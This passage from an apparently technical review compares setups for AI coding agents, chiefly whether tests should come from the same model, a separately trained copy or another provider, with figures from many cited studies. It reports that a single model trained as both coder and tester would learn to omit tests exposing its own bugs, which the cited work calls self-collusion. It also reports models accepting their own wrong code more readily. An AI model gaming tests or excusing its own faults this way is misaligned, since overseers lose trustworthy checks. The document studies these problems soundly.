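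Ron and colleagues trace most of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake looks more like bad geometry than ambiguity, so clearer wording might not prevent it. Two other conditions were ambiguous, because rounding made two ways of measuring an angle give different answers.

Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once, which gives 210 pairs of failing programs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is only possible if 16 programs all failed on the same inputs and two others matched each other. A third of the 48 programs therefore had identical failures, although they came from different tools and used different languages.

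Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible sets of three programs and counted a failure when at least two of the three were wrong. Single programs averaged 387 failures, while sets of three averaged 131. 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. Voting removed most of the individual mistakes but not the shared one, and the sets that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. According to Littlewood and colleagues, sets of three programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some sets were less reliable than some single programs.

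Ron and colleagues also compared programs from the same agent tool with programs from different ones. When both programs failed some tests, their failures were identical in 34 of 52 same-tool pairs (65%) and 87 of 158 cross-tool pairs (55%). Among all pairs, including those with a faultless program, the figures were 15% and 10%. These figures are weak evidence about two agents on one model, because programs from the same tool often came from different models; Claude Code, for instance, ran five. The researchers also generated only one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so they could not measure how much repeated attempts differ.

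### Programs from the same model

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) made that comparison. Twelve models attempted 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, five times for each combination. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

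If two programs fail independently, one failing Fᵢ of T tests and the other Fⱼ, they should share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. For example, programs that fail four and five of ten tests should share two. Nogueira and colleagues found that pairs exceeded this prediction by an average of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The excess was significant for 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases. The calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the excess comes from variation in test difficulty, an effect Eckhardt and Lee described.

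Programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different models, by 0.36 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. For GPT-OSS, one of the strongest models in the study, the difference on edge cases was 1.47 standard deviations. Programs from the same model therefore shared that model's habits most strongly on unusual inputs, which careful testers also tend to check.

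The researchers then measured how much of the possible benefit a majority vote achieved:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

Each R is the chance of passing every test for a problem. If single programs passed 88% of the time, and a vote passed 91% of the time but would have passed 95% if failures were independent, the effectiveness would be (91 − 88)/(95 − 88), or about 0.43.

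| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All with one prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With at least two prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Repeated attempts by one model achieved only about a quarter of the benefit expected if their mistakes were independent. Mixing models helped most, but still achieved less than half of that benefit. Mixing prompt styles made little difference. The styles were a plain request, step-by-step reasoning and a request for an unconventional solution, so they differed from each other less than instructions for writing code differ from instructions for writing tests. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that telling one model to "act as a tester" does much to change its mistakes.

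The effectiveness scores measure how much voting helps, not how good the programs are. Sets of five programs from one model passed 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed sets, because more programs from the strong models had survived the basic tests. Sets from GPT-OSS alone passed 98% of the time, and no combination of models did better.

Counting failures can also hide a common cause. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs, including 34 for a problem about which cells of a grid connect. These 34 showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall figures, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

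The contest problems had precise descriptions and a single correct behaviour, so many of the shared failures came from poor reasoning or slow algorithms rather than ambiguous descriptions. The study also left out the largest models. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but each model's own attempts still tended to fail together.

### From programs to tests

These experiments compared programs with other programs, and none had one agent write tests for another's code. They support the general expectation that a tester is more likely to make a mistake where an implementer on the same model has made one. But they don't show what percentage of mistakes the two would share, because a test differs from a second program in ways that could raise or lower the number of hidden bugs.

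A tester has some advantages over a second program in a vote. One disagreement is enough to reveal a problem, whereas a vote needs a correct majority. The tester also has to work out the result for only one input at a time, not write a method that works for every input. In one of Nogueira and colleagues' problems, many programs were too slow on large inputs. A tester could choose the same slow algorithm and still expect the right answer, and its test would catch the slow program if the test used a large enough input and a time limit.

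But a tester tries only a few inputs. The circle mistake affected about 419 of a million random inputs, so 20 random tests would have less than a 1% chance of including one. Even a tester that understands the geometry has to think to try three points that form a wide angle. Two complete programs can both run on all million inputs, and comparing their outputs will show every difference.

In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the tests missed some faults because they never reached the faulty code, and others because they expected the wrong result. The share of faults missed is therefore not the rate of shared misreadings either.

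### The correlated-error argument

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that having one AI agent check another's code without an outside reference is circular. Both agents work from the same code and have similar training, so they tend to miss the same things. According to Zietsman, the chance that both miss a bug then approaches the chance that a single agent misses it. A reviewing agent from a different company reduces the overlap but still has no statement of what the code should do. Zietsman therefore recommends executable specifications, which are examples with fixed expected results that the harness can run.

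The claim about joint misses describes the extreme case in which every t is 0 or 1. Nogueira and colleagues' results show that two attempts by one model are usually less alike than that, since voting among attempts still achieved about a quarter of the possible benefit. Zietsman's own experiments come closer to the extreme. Zietsman tested code reviewers, not test writers, and gave them short functions, each with one planted bug and no specification. Claude found all five textbook boundary errors in every run. In another experiment, the bugs broke rules from specialised fields, and four agents reviewed each function five times.

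| Broken rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Household electricity bills | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Claude missed two of the five bugs every time and never missed the others, so its average miss rate was 40%. Two Claude reviews would miss the same 40% of the bugs, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. Neither Claude nor Gemini ever spotted the medical rule, so they would both miss 20%, compared with 8% under independence. On these functions, a second review by the same model would have added nothing, as Zietsman's argument predicts.

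But there were only five functions, and Zietsman chose rules that the reviewers were unlikely to know. The bugs were also deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show that a model overlooks its own natural mistakes. In the fuel example, Claude stated the swapped reserve times as the official rule in all five runs. A tester with the same belief would reject a correct program.

Zietsman also cites Ma and colleagues (2025), who studied test generation, as confirmation. By Zietsman's account, they found that model-written tests focus on the errors models make and neglect the wider range of human errors. This could equally count against the argument, because tests aimed at typical model errors should be useful when a model wrote the code.

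A specification is most justified when the agents lack a fact. One sentence in a specification would have supplied the medical rule, which no number of reviewers would have done. Haeri and Ghelichi found something similar when they gave testers the missing rules.

Yet a written specification does not make errors independent. The students, the agents in the repeated experiment and the models in Nogueira and colleagues' study all had written requirements, and their programs still failed together. An executable specification is less ambiguous, since an example such as "these three points fit inside a circle of radius 2.2" leaves nothing to interpret. But if an agent running on the same model as the implementer writes the examples from the prose, they can contain the same wrong answer as the code. It therefore matters most that a person checks the examples for the few requirements where mistakes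 are likely to coincide.

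## Choosing the same model, separately trained copies or another provider

A tester on the implementer's own model is more likely to repeat the implementer's mistakes than a tester on a different model. But a different model may also write worse tests, and the team can then lose more through weak tests than it gains from independence. The main choices, from least to most separate, are:

| Tester | What differs from the implementer | What it requires |
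|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | Instructions and context | A new session |
| Separately trained copy | Instructions, context and the last stage of training | Access to the model's weights, training tasks and usually reference solutions |
| Another model from the same provider | Instructions, context, and usually size and training | No new supplier |
| Model from another provider | Instructions, context, training and developer | A second supplier, and permission to send it the specification |

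### The same model in a fresh context

A model can find faults in its own work. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes this to four differences: the checking agent has a narrower task, may see several attempts that disagree, can use its tools to settle one particular claim, and can follow checklists from earlier failures. An implementer building the shop's whole checkout also has to think about discounts, stock and payment. A tester given only the shipping rules and a checklist that says to test both sides of every limit will probably try an order of exactly 50. These differences don't help if the model always takes "over 50" to include 50, because the tester then makes the same mistake as the implementer.

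Sion and April compared a same-model tester with one from another provider. In their framework, the implementer produces the program, the tester produces evidence about it, and a person decides whether to release it. Before any code exists, the person approves a "verification contract", which breaks each requirement into claims that a test could disprove and states what evidence each claim needs. The shop's contract might require tests above and below 50. The tester reports defects but never repairs them, because repairing code would make it a second implementer. A final report lists each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified, and gives no overall score.

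The experiment covered only part of this framework. Testers worked directly from the specification, and nobody produced contracts or reports. The implementer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, built three small Python services with ten requirements each. Sion and April wrote the specification, hidden tests and 14 seeded faults for a service that handled documents and payments. To reduce their influence, they had Mistral Medium 3.5 write a room-booking service with 17 faults and had Qwen 3.7-Plus write an equipment-loan service with 15. Each fault was a single edit that left the reference solution passing a few visible tests but failing the hidden ones.

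Each service had five runs, and in each run every arrangement started from the same finished program. The table shows the percentage of seeded faults that each set of tests caught. The last column gives the three services equal weight.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The implementer | 77.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 85.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 tester, specification only | 84.3 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
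| Sonnet 5.5 tester, code from the start | 91.4 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 tester, specification first, then code | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.5 tester, specification first, then code | 72.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.1 |

Before the runs, Sion and April registered two hypotheses: that the two-phase Sonnet tester would catch more faults than the implementer's own tests, and that the two providers' testers would differ, in either direction. They compared how often each arrangement caught each of the 46 faults. Eleven faults favoured the Sonnet tester, one favoured the implementer, and 34 were ties. If neither were better, a split of 12 faults at least this uneven would have a probability of

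2 × (1 + 12)/2¹² ≈ 0.006.

The Sonnet tester did better than the GPT-5.5 tester on 13 faults and worse on none, and the two tied on 33 (p = 0.0005 after correction for testing two hypotheses). On the two services that other models had written, the Sonnet tester did better than the implementer on seven faults and worse on none, but all seven were in the room booking service.

The implementer had mostly missed interactions that its code handled correctly, such as the payment key tied to the user and the marker that records a user's place in a long list of documents. The implementer's tests caught the seeded faults in these two interactions in zero of ten chances, while the two-phase Sonnet tester caught them in six of ten.

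With 46 faults and five runs, each tester had 230 chances to catch a fault. The two-phase Sonnet tester caught 220. Tests from both phases caught 186 of these, only the tests written from the specification before seeing the code caught 27, and only the tests added afterwards caught seven. For GPT-5.5, those last three counts were 106, 78 and 13.

The Sonnet tester that had the code from the start did better than the one that had only the specification. Konstantinou and colleagues found that testers caught fewer faults once they had seen the code, but those testers were shown faulty programs, while every program in this experiment was correct and so could not mislead them. The missed faults that the harness showed these testers came from altering the implementer's program, so they were separate from the 46 faults used for scoring.

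Starting from the specification also led testers to report at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. The Sonnet testers usually noticed two of the deliberate gaps: whether upper- and lower-case letters outside the basic English alphabet should match, and whether an empty payment key was valid. GPT-5.5, given the same specification, never raised either. No tester asked whether an administrator could read every user's documents.

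### False alarms and the limits of the comparison

Sion and April also used the tests as a release gate, which blocked a program if any test failed. All the programs were correct, but the two-phase Sonnet tester blocked 14 of 15, and the GPT-5.5 tester blocked four. The main cause was a defect in the harness, which called every test function without arguments. Any test that took its inputs from a list of cases therefore crashed on every program, including the reference solution. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests counted as invalid.

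After Sion and April ran those tests properly, the Sonnet tester still blocked eight correct programs and the GPT-5.5 tester blocked none. Fault detection hardly changed. The Sonnet tester caught 221 of 230 faults, the GPT-5.5 tester caught 200, and the implementer's own tests caught 196.

Of the two-phase Sonnet tester's tests, 0.7% were wrong, compared with 2.3% for GPT-5.5. Even 0.7% matters in a large suite, since a set of 100 tests would include at least one wrong test about half the time. Some wrong tests also pass a check against the reference solution. Two of the blocked programs failed tests that required the service to accept passwords containing characters it could not encode. The specification did not cover such passwords, and the reference solution happened to accept them.

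Unlike the invalid frozen tests in ExecCritic, the false alarms did not damage the programs, because the implementer could reject a counterexample that contradicted the specification. In one run, it correctly explained that the harness had called the test functions without their arguments.

A more serious limit of the comparison between providers is that Sonnet 5.5 never wrote a faulty program, so neither tester could share or catch one of its misreadings. Catching such mistakes is the main reason to choose another provider, but the experiment only measured how thoroughly each tester covered a specification that the implementer had already understood.

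Because the study used only one pair of models, its result also cannot separate the effect of the provider from that of the model's ability. Effort differed too, since both testers ran on their providers' default settings. The GPT-5.5 tester used about 70,000 tokens per service, and the two-phase Sonnet tester used 126,000. The specifications were also unusually precise. After a pilot, Sion and April rewrote the one for documents and payments to spell out four subtle interactions. The study is good evidence for giving a same-model tester a fresh context when the specification is clear, but it provides little evidence about ambiguous requirements.

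### Two copies trained for opposite goals

A team that can train its own models can start with two copies and train one to write code and the other to write tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, explain why training a single model for both jobs can go wrong. Let p be the share of new tests that a program passes, and v the share of those tests that are valid. At the start of training, Code-A1's rewards are

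R_code = p

R_test = ½v + ½(1 − p).

The tester earns more when valid tests make the program fail. But if one model received both rewards, its total would be

R_code + R_test = ½ + ½v + ½p,

which rises when the program passes more tests. Suppose the model's shipping function wrongly gives free delivery at exactly 50, and the model writes five valid tests. If it leaves out the order of exactly 50, every test passes and the total is 1.5. If it includes that order, one test fails and the total drops to 1.4. Training would therefore favour leaving out the one test that exposes the bug. A separate tester would earn 0.5 for the easy tests and 0.6 for the set with the order of exactly 50, so its incentive runs the other way.

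Wang and colleagues call the single model's behaviour self-collusion. Earlier systems prevented it by hiding the code from the model while it wrote tests. This stopped the model from writing easy tests that its buggy code would pass, but also from writing hard tests that targeted the bugs. Code-A1 can show the tester the code because the tester and the coder are separate copies with opposed rewards.

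The two copies start from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model. The tester first learns the test format from examples, and then both copies train together on 9,688 programming problems. The harness runs every test on a reference solution, discards tests that crash and corrects wrong expected results. It also keeps a record of tests that earlier programs failed. The implementer is rewarded partly for passing these recorded tests, and the tester partly for writing harder ones.

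One problem was to find all the distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. An early program returned the same set more than once when the list contained repeated numbers, but it passed the human-written tests. After training, the tester wrote cases such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which expose the bug.

The gain in coding was small. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

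| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| One model in both roles, code hidden while it writes tests | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Implementer only, with human-written tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Two copies with opposed rewards | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Two copies beat a single model doing both jobs by 1.07, 1.48 and 0.33 points. Separate weights do not seem to explain even that small advantage, because when the 1.5B tester could not see the code, the two copies scored 55.00, slightly below the single model's 55.88. The advantage probably came from letting the tester see the code, which the opposed rewards made safe. Wang and colleagues did not train a single model that could see its own code while writing tests, so the results do not show how serious self-collusion would have been.

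The trained testers wrote more accurate tests than the single models did, but their tests caught slightly fewer seeded faults. At 7B, 37.2% of the trained testers' tests were accurate and their mutation score was 53.1%, compared with 35.1% and 55.6% for the single models.

A separate experiment used the 3B models' tests to choose among 16 candidate programs. The original model scored 60.84 without this selection, 65.13 when it chose using its own tests, and 65.82 when it used the trained tester's tests. Most of the benefit therefore required no training. In ExecCritic, training the tester mattered more because the untrained model's tests were so often invalid.

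This kind of training needs a correct program for every practice problem, so it makes sense for a team that already trains open models and has such programs. A team that only prompts an existing model doesn't reward it for writing easy tests, so the team doesn't need separate copies to avoid self-collusion.

### A different model from the same provider

Models from one provider often share training data and methods, so changing models within the family may bring only part of the independence that another provider offers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. None involved writing code. One model answered each question, and another judged whether the answer was correct. The usefulness of a judge was its "verifier gain":

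gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 72% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, using the judge gains 12 percentage points of accuracy. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger when the judge was another model from the same family, and largest when the judge was from a different family. The more similar two models' answers were, the smaller the gain when one judged the other.

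Stronger models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They gained little from rechecking their own answers, possibly because they had already checked their work the first time, which left fewer errors to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The judges in these experiments saw the finished answer. A tester that works only from the specification doesn't see the code and so can't judge it leniently, which means that using a different model family may matter less. Using another model from the same provider makes the most sense when the implementer runs on a cheaper model and the provider has a better one for writing tests.

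### How models judge their own code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether coding agents are less reliable when they review their own model's work. They took 109 wrong programs from each of ten models and paired each with a correct program by the same model for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs, without being told which model had written each one. A reviewer could write and run tests before it accepted or rejected a program.

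Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct programs. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong program and accepted its correct partner in only 18.8% of pairs.

Several models were more lenient towards their own code:

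| Reviewer | Own wrong programs accepted | Other models' wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

For the other four, the difference was within five points and could have been chance. The GPT models also rejected fewer of their own correct programs, 14–34% compared with 45–61% for other models' programs. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 30 to 36 points and their rejection of correct ones fell by 27 to 31. With equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, these changes would nearly cancel, and accuracy would change by roughly −4.5 to +0.5 points. The GPT models were much more lenient with their own code but only slightly worse, if at all, at telling correct programs from wrong ones. That leniency still matters at a release gate, because the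 gate exists to stop wrong programs.

Hiding who wrote an answer does not stop a model from favoring its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model it tested on questions about medical images was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it was not told so. The comparison controlled for how lenient each model was overall and how convincing each model's errors were.

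Some of a model's preference for its own code may come from style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini, a neutral judge, preferred Haiku's 63.4% of the time. When only one of the two solutions contained a written description of the function, Haiku chose that one 84% of the time. Hiding the code from the tester keeps its style from swaying the tester, without requiring a second provider.

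Tests written without seeing the code can still be poor. Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write test suites from the specification alone, and only 30–56% of the suites passed the developers' correct program. Claude Fable 5's suites were the most accurate but failed only 13% of the model's own wrong programs. GLM-5.2's suites failed 84% of its wrong programs but also more than half of the correct ones. The 13% figure comes from seven projects and has a confidence interval of 1% to 29%. These projects were also much harder than Sion and April's small services.

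### Stronger and weaker reviewers

A model's ability can matter more than the choice of provider. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems. The reviewer could not run anything and either returned the draft unchanged or rewrote it.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
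|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude fixed 26 of GPT's failing drafts and broke five working ones. GPT fixed three of Claude's failing drafts and broke 13 working ones. When GPT took a second look at its own drafts, it fixed 21 and broke six, which is about 70% of the net gain Claude achieved on them. No pair did better than Claude working alone.

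The harm here came from reviewers that could rewrite a working program. A tester that cannot edit the code can't break it directly, but its false alarms can still lead the implementer to break it. Some of the fixes also had little to do with understanding the problem. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program.

A mixed pair of models can outperform two reviews by one model just because the other model is better at finding errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*, in pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%. But on the pieces where every review had succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference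 that was not statistically significant. Most of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews could therefore have come from GPT-5.4's ability.

On the code alone, Claude had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 with the same prompt (40.7% against 29.8%), while GPT-5.4 scored higher on documents. These figures are tentative because Song had no original output for the Claude reviews, and the automatic scoring compared findings with Korean descriptions, although most of the Claude reviews in the first run were in English. The 56.7% was also the best result among several combinations of runs, the lowest of which scored 44.7%.

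### Weighing skill against difference

The trade-off can be put in a simple formula. Let h be the share of the implementer's faults that a tester would hide by making the same mistake, and s the share of the remaining faults that its tests would catch. The tester then catches

d = (1 − h)s

of the implementer's faults. A different model should lower h, but it may lower s as well. As rough values for s, take Sion and April's averages, 95.4% for the same-model tester and 85.1% for the other provider's.

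| Faults the same-model tester hides | Faults it catches | Most that the other provider's tester can hide and still match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | It cannot match it |
| 30% | 67% | 22% |
| 50% | 48% | 44% |

If the same-model tester misses fewer than about 11% of the faults because it shares the coder's mistakes, the weaker tester cannot catch up even if it never shares a mistake, but if it misses half of them this way, the weaker tester needs to be only slightly more independent. The theory of coincident failure explains why this share, h, is above zero but does not give its value for a particular pair of agents.

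A team doesn't need to estimate h and s separately, because it can measure d on mistakes that its implementer has really made:

1. Collect 30 or more past faults, with the specification as it stood at the time and the corrected program.
2. Have each candidate tester write tests from that specification, without seeing the code.
3. Count a fault as caught only if a test fails on the faulty program and passes on the corrected one.
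4. Record how often each suite rejects a corrected program.

The faults should come from every stage of the work. If a team already uses a same-model tester and collects only bugs that reached users, its sample will contain only faults that tester missed, and any other model will look better. Small differences are also weak evidence that one tester is better. If two testers are equally good and 12 faults were each caught by only one of them, the probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to three is about 0.15, and for ten to two it is about 0.04.

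Without such a collection, the same model in a fresh context is a reasonable starting point for the tester when the implementer runs on the best model available and the specification is precise. If the implementer runs on a cheaper model, the tester should be the strongest model the team can afford, from any provider. When a model from a different provider than the implementer's writes equally good tests, it is the better choice because it may share fewer of the implementer's mistakes.

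For requirements where a misreading would cause serious problems, a team can add a tester from another provider instead of replacing the first one. Each can catch faults that the other misses. Where they expect different results, the harness can add the case to the list of open questions. The gain may be modest, as it was when *TestSuiteBench* combined suites from three providers. A second suite also brings more false alarms, so the team may want to use the second tester only for the few requirements that justify the extra review.

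## Finding out whether the separation or the extra computation helped

Suppose the shop's team adds a separate tester, and its agents then solve 75% of their tasks instead of 70%. The team wanted to try giving the tester its own context. But the tester also uses more tokens, its prompt asks for edge cases, its tests run against the program, and each failure gives the implementer another attempt. Any of these other changes could explain the five-point gain, and the team could have made them all with a single agent.

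An equal-compute comparison gives every arrangement the same number of tokens or model calls, which rules out extra computation as an explanation for better results. The published comparisons for AgentCoder and most similar frameworks don't do this.

### Repairs compared with fresh attempts

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model should repair a failed program or write a new one. Their tasks were short Python problems that came with tests. In self-repair, the model writes n programs, runs them on the tests, and makes r attempts to explain and repair each failure. This produces up to n + nr programs. The researchers compared self-repair with pass@k for the same model, setting k to that total.

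On 300 problems from the APPS benchmark, GPT-4 scored about 5% higher when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once than when it wrote 20 fresh programs. It scored about 3% lower with two programs and ten repairs of each than with 22 fresh programs. The best repair setting beat fresh attempts by only about 8%.

Better explanations of the failures helped more. When human programmers wrote the explanations instead of GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. A separate tester could therefore justify the extra tokens if it explained failures better than the implementer can. The models are old, though, and both methods had reliable tests. An agent that has to write its own tests gains less from fresh attempts, because it may not recognise the successful one.

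### Equal budgets on tasks other than coding

In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of planner, executor and critic on household chores in a text game and shopping on a simulated website. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played every role. Each arrangement had roughly 2,500 model calls to improve its prompts, and then attempted 134 new chores.

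The team completed 76.9% of the chores and the single agent 75.4%. The team succeeded on nine chores that the single agent failed, and the single agent succeeded on seven that the team failed. Chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.80). The team also used 1.8 times as many calls per chore, because the researchers equalised the number of calls only while the prompts were improving. On the shopping tasks, the team scored lower than the single agent, but not significantly.

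Dylan and colleagues conclude that the team added overhead without a benefit. Their results fit that conclusion but can't establish it, since a 95% confidence interval for the difference on the chores runs from about −4 to +7 percentage points. The planner and critic also never acquired their own instructions, which the researchers attribute to the small model. Running a tester's tests gives the implementer test results, which another opinion from the same model can't provide.

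Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested teams of agents on competition mathematics and college science. They changed only the role instructions and kept the number of agents, the call budget and the evaluator the same. Removing the planner, executor and reviewer roles did not make first answers less accurate, and teams without roles recovered more often after a wrong first answer. With gemma-4 on the mathematics problems, teams without roles corrected 60.9% of their failures, compared with 22.2% for teams with roles.

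The reviewer caused much of this difference. It had to approve each answer before the evaluator checked it, and it often refused, so the teams with roles submitted 1.27 answers per failed problem, compared with 3.20 for the others. When the researchers overrode the reviewer on 400 problems and submitted every answer, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3% with the same role prompts. Similarly, two arrangements of coding agents with equal token budgets may differ in how often they find out that a program is wrong. More feedback was always useful in this experiment because the evaluator knew the correct answers, but with generated tests it also means more false alarms.

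In one version of the study, the researchers removed the roles but also left the evaluator's feedback out of the new prompt. Recovery fell to 5.1%, which made the roles look valuable. A team that rewrites a prompt to test separation should check that each agent still receives the same test results.

### Equal budgets in coding

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven frameworks on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Of 300 real bugs, the two multi-agent frameworks repaired 10 and 31, while four of the five single-agent frameworks each repaired about half. This is weak evidence about the effect of the number of agents, because both multi-agent frameworks lacked the tools for producing a patch in the right format. The fifth single-agent framework also lacked them and repaired only 15.

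The same study shows more clearly how much extra attempts can help. SE-Agent, a single agent that learns from its failed attempts, repaired 142 bugs in its first round, 159 in its second and 161 in its third. The second round cost $38 and the third $41. A team that added a tester instead of a second round and repaired 17 more bugs might well have credited the tester, even though a second round produced the same gain without one.

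A more recent study, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), tracked score and cost throughout each run as OpenAI's Codex built whole programs, either alone or with permission to delegate to subagents. On ProgramBench, the agents could run a finished copy of the program they had to rebuild, while on NL2Repo they had only a written specification. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark.

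| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task.

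On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points and its cost by 275%. Adding a sentence to the single agent's prompt that told it to record the original program's behaviour first and check everything afterwards raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. The median gain from the sentence was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 from subagents, so a few tasks account for much of the sentence's average gain. The sentence made little difference with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

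These subagents mostly shared the work of building the program, so the study did not measure the effect of a separate tester. But it does show that better checking instructions for one agent can account for part of a gain that seems to come from adding agents. The agent does, however, need something reliable to check against. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to check every example in the specification, and its score fell on all four.

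Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, come closer to the question of testers, because some of their teams used extra agents only to verify the lead agent's program. They did not equalise the budgets. Instead, they divided each team's gain by its extra cost:

efficiency = (R_team − R_single) / (C_team − C_single),

where R is the average score and C the total cost. Extra agents that explored the original program before coding gained 3.8 points per $100. No other use of them, including verification, gained more than 2.4, and adding more than four verifiers brought little further improvement. Finding out what the program should do was a better use of money than checking it afterwards. A tester that works only from the specification does some of this early work, but these verifiers came in once the lead had written its program.

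*CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) found a small advantage for a team of agents over a single agent given about as much computing time. The team's programs passed 48.25% of the tests, and the single agent's passed 45.80%. Neither completed any task in full, so the difference reflects better partial programs.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) warns against using too many tokens on review. It divided a budget of 10,000 tokens between writing code, running it and reviewing it. The system solved 14 of 15 hard tasks when writing got 80% of the tokens, and 10 when the shares were equal. The smallest writing shares may have left too little room for a complete program, so the result can't be assumed to hold for larger budgets.

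For code review, *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that single agents performed about as well as multi-agent systems and sometimes better. None of these coding studies compared one agent writing both code and tests with a separate implementer and tester using the same amount of computation, so the benefit of separation itself remains unmeasured.

### Whether the tests change the outcome at all

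When Chen and colleagues prompted models to write more or fewer tests, the number of bugs fixed did not change significantly, but which bugs were fixed changed a good deal. GPT-5.2 fixed 359 of 500 bugs both with its ordinary prompt and with a prompt to write tests. With the test-writing prompt, it fixed 27 bugs that it hadn't fixed before, failed to fix 27 that it had fixed before, and wrote 20% more output tokens.

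When Chen and colleagues discouraged Kimi K2 Thinking from writing tests, it read 49% fewer tokens and fixed 13 fewer bugs. The confidence interval for the change in its fix rate runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The tests may therefore have helped, but the experiment was too small to tell. The researchers say their results do not show that the two prompts are equally effective.

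### Solving more tasks or releasing fewer faults

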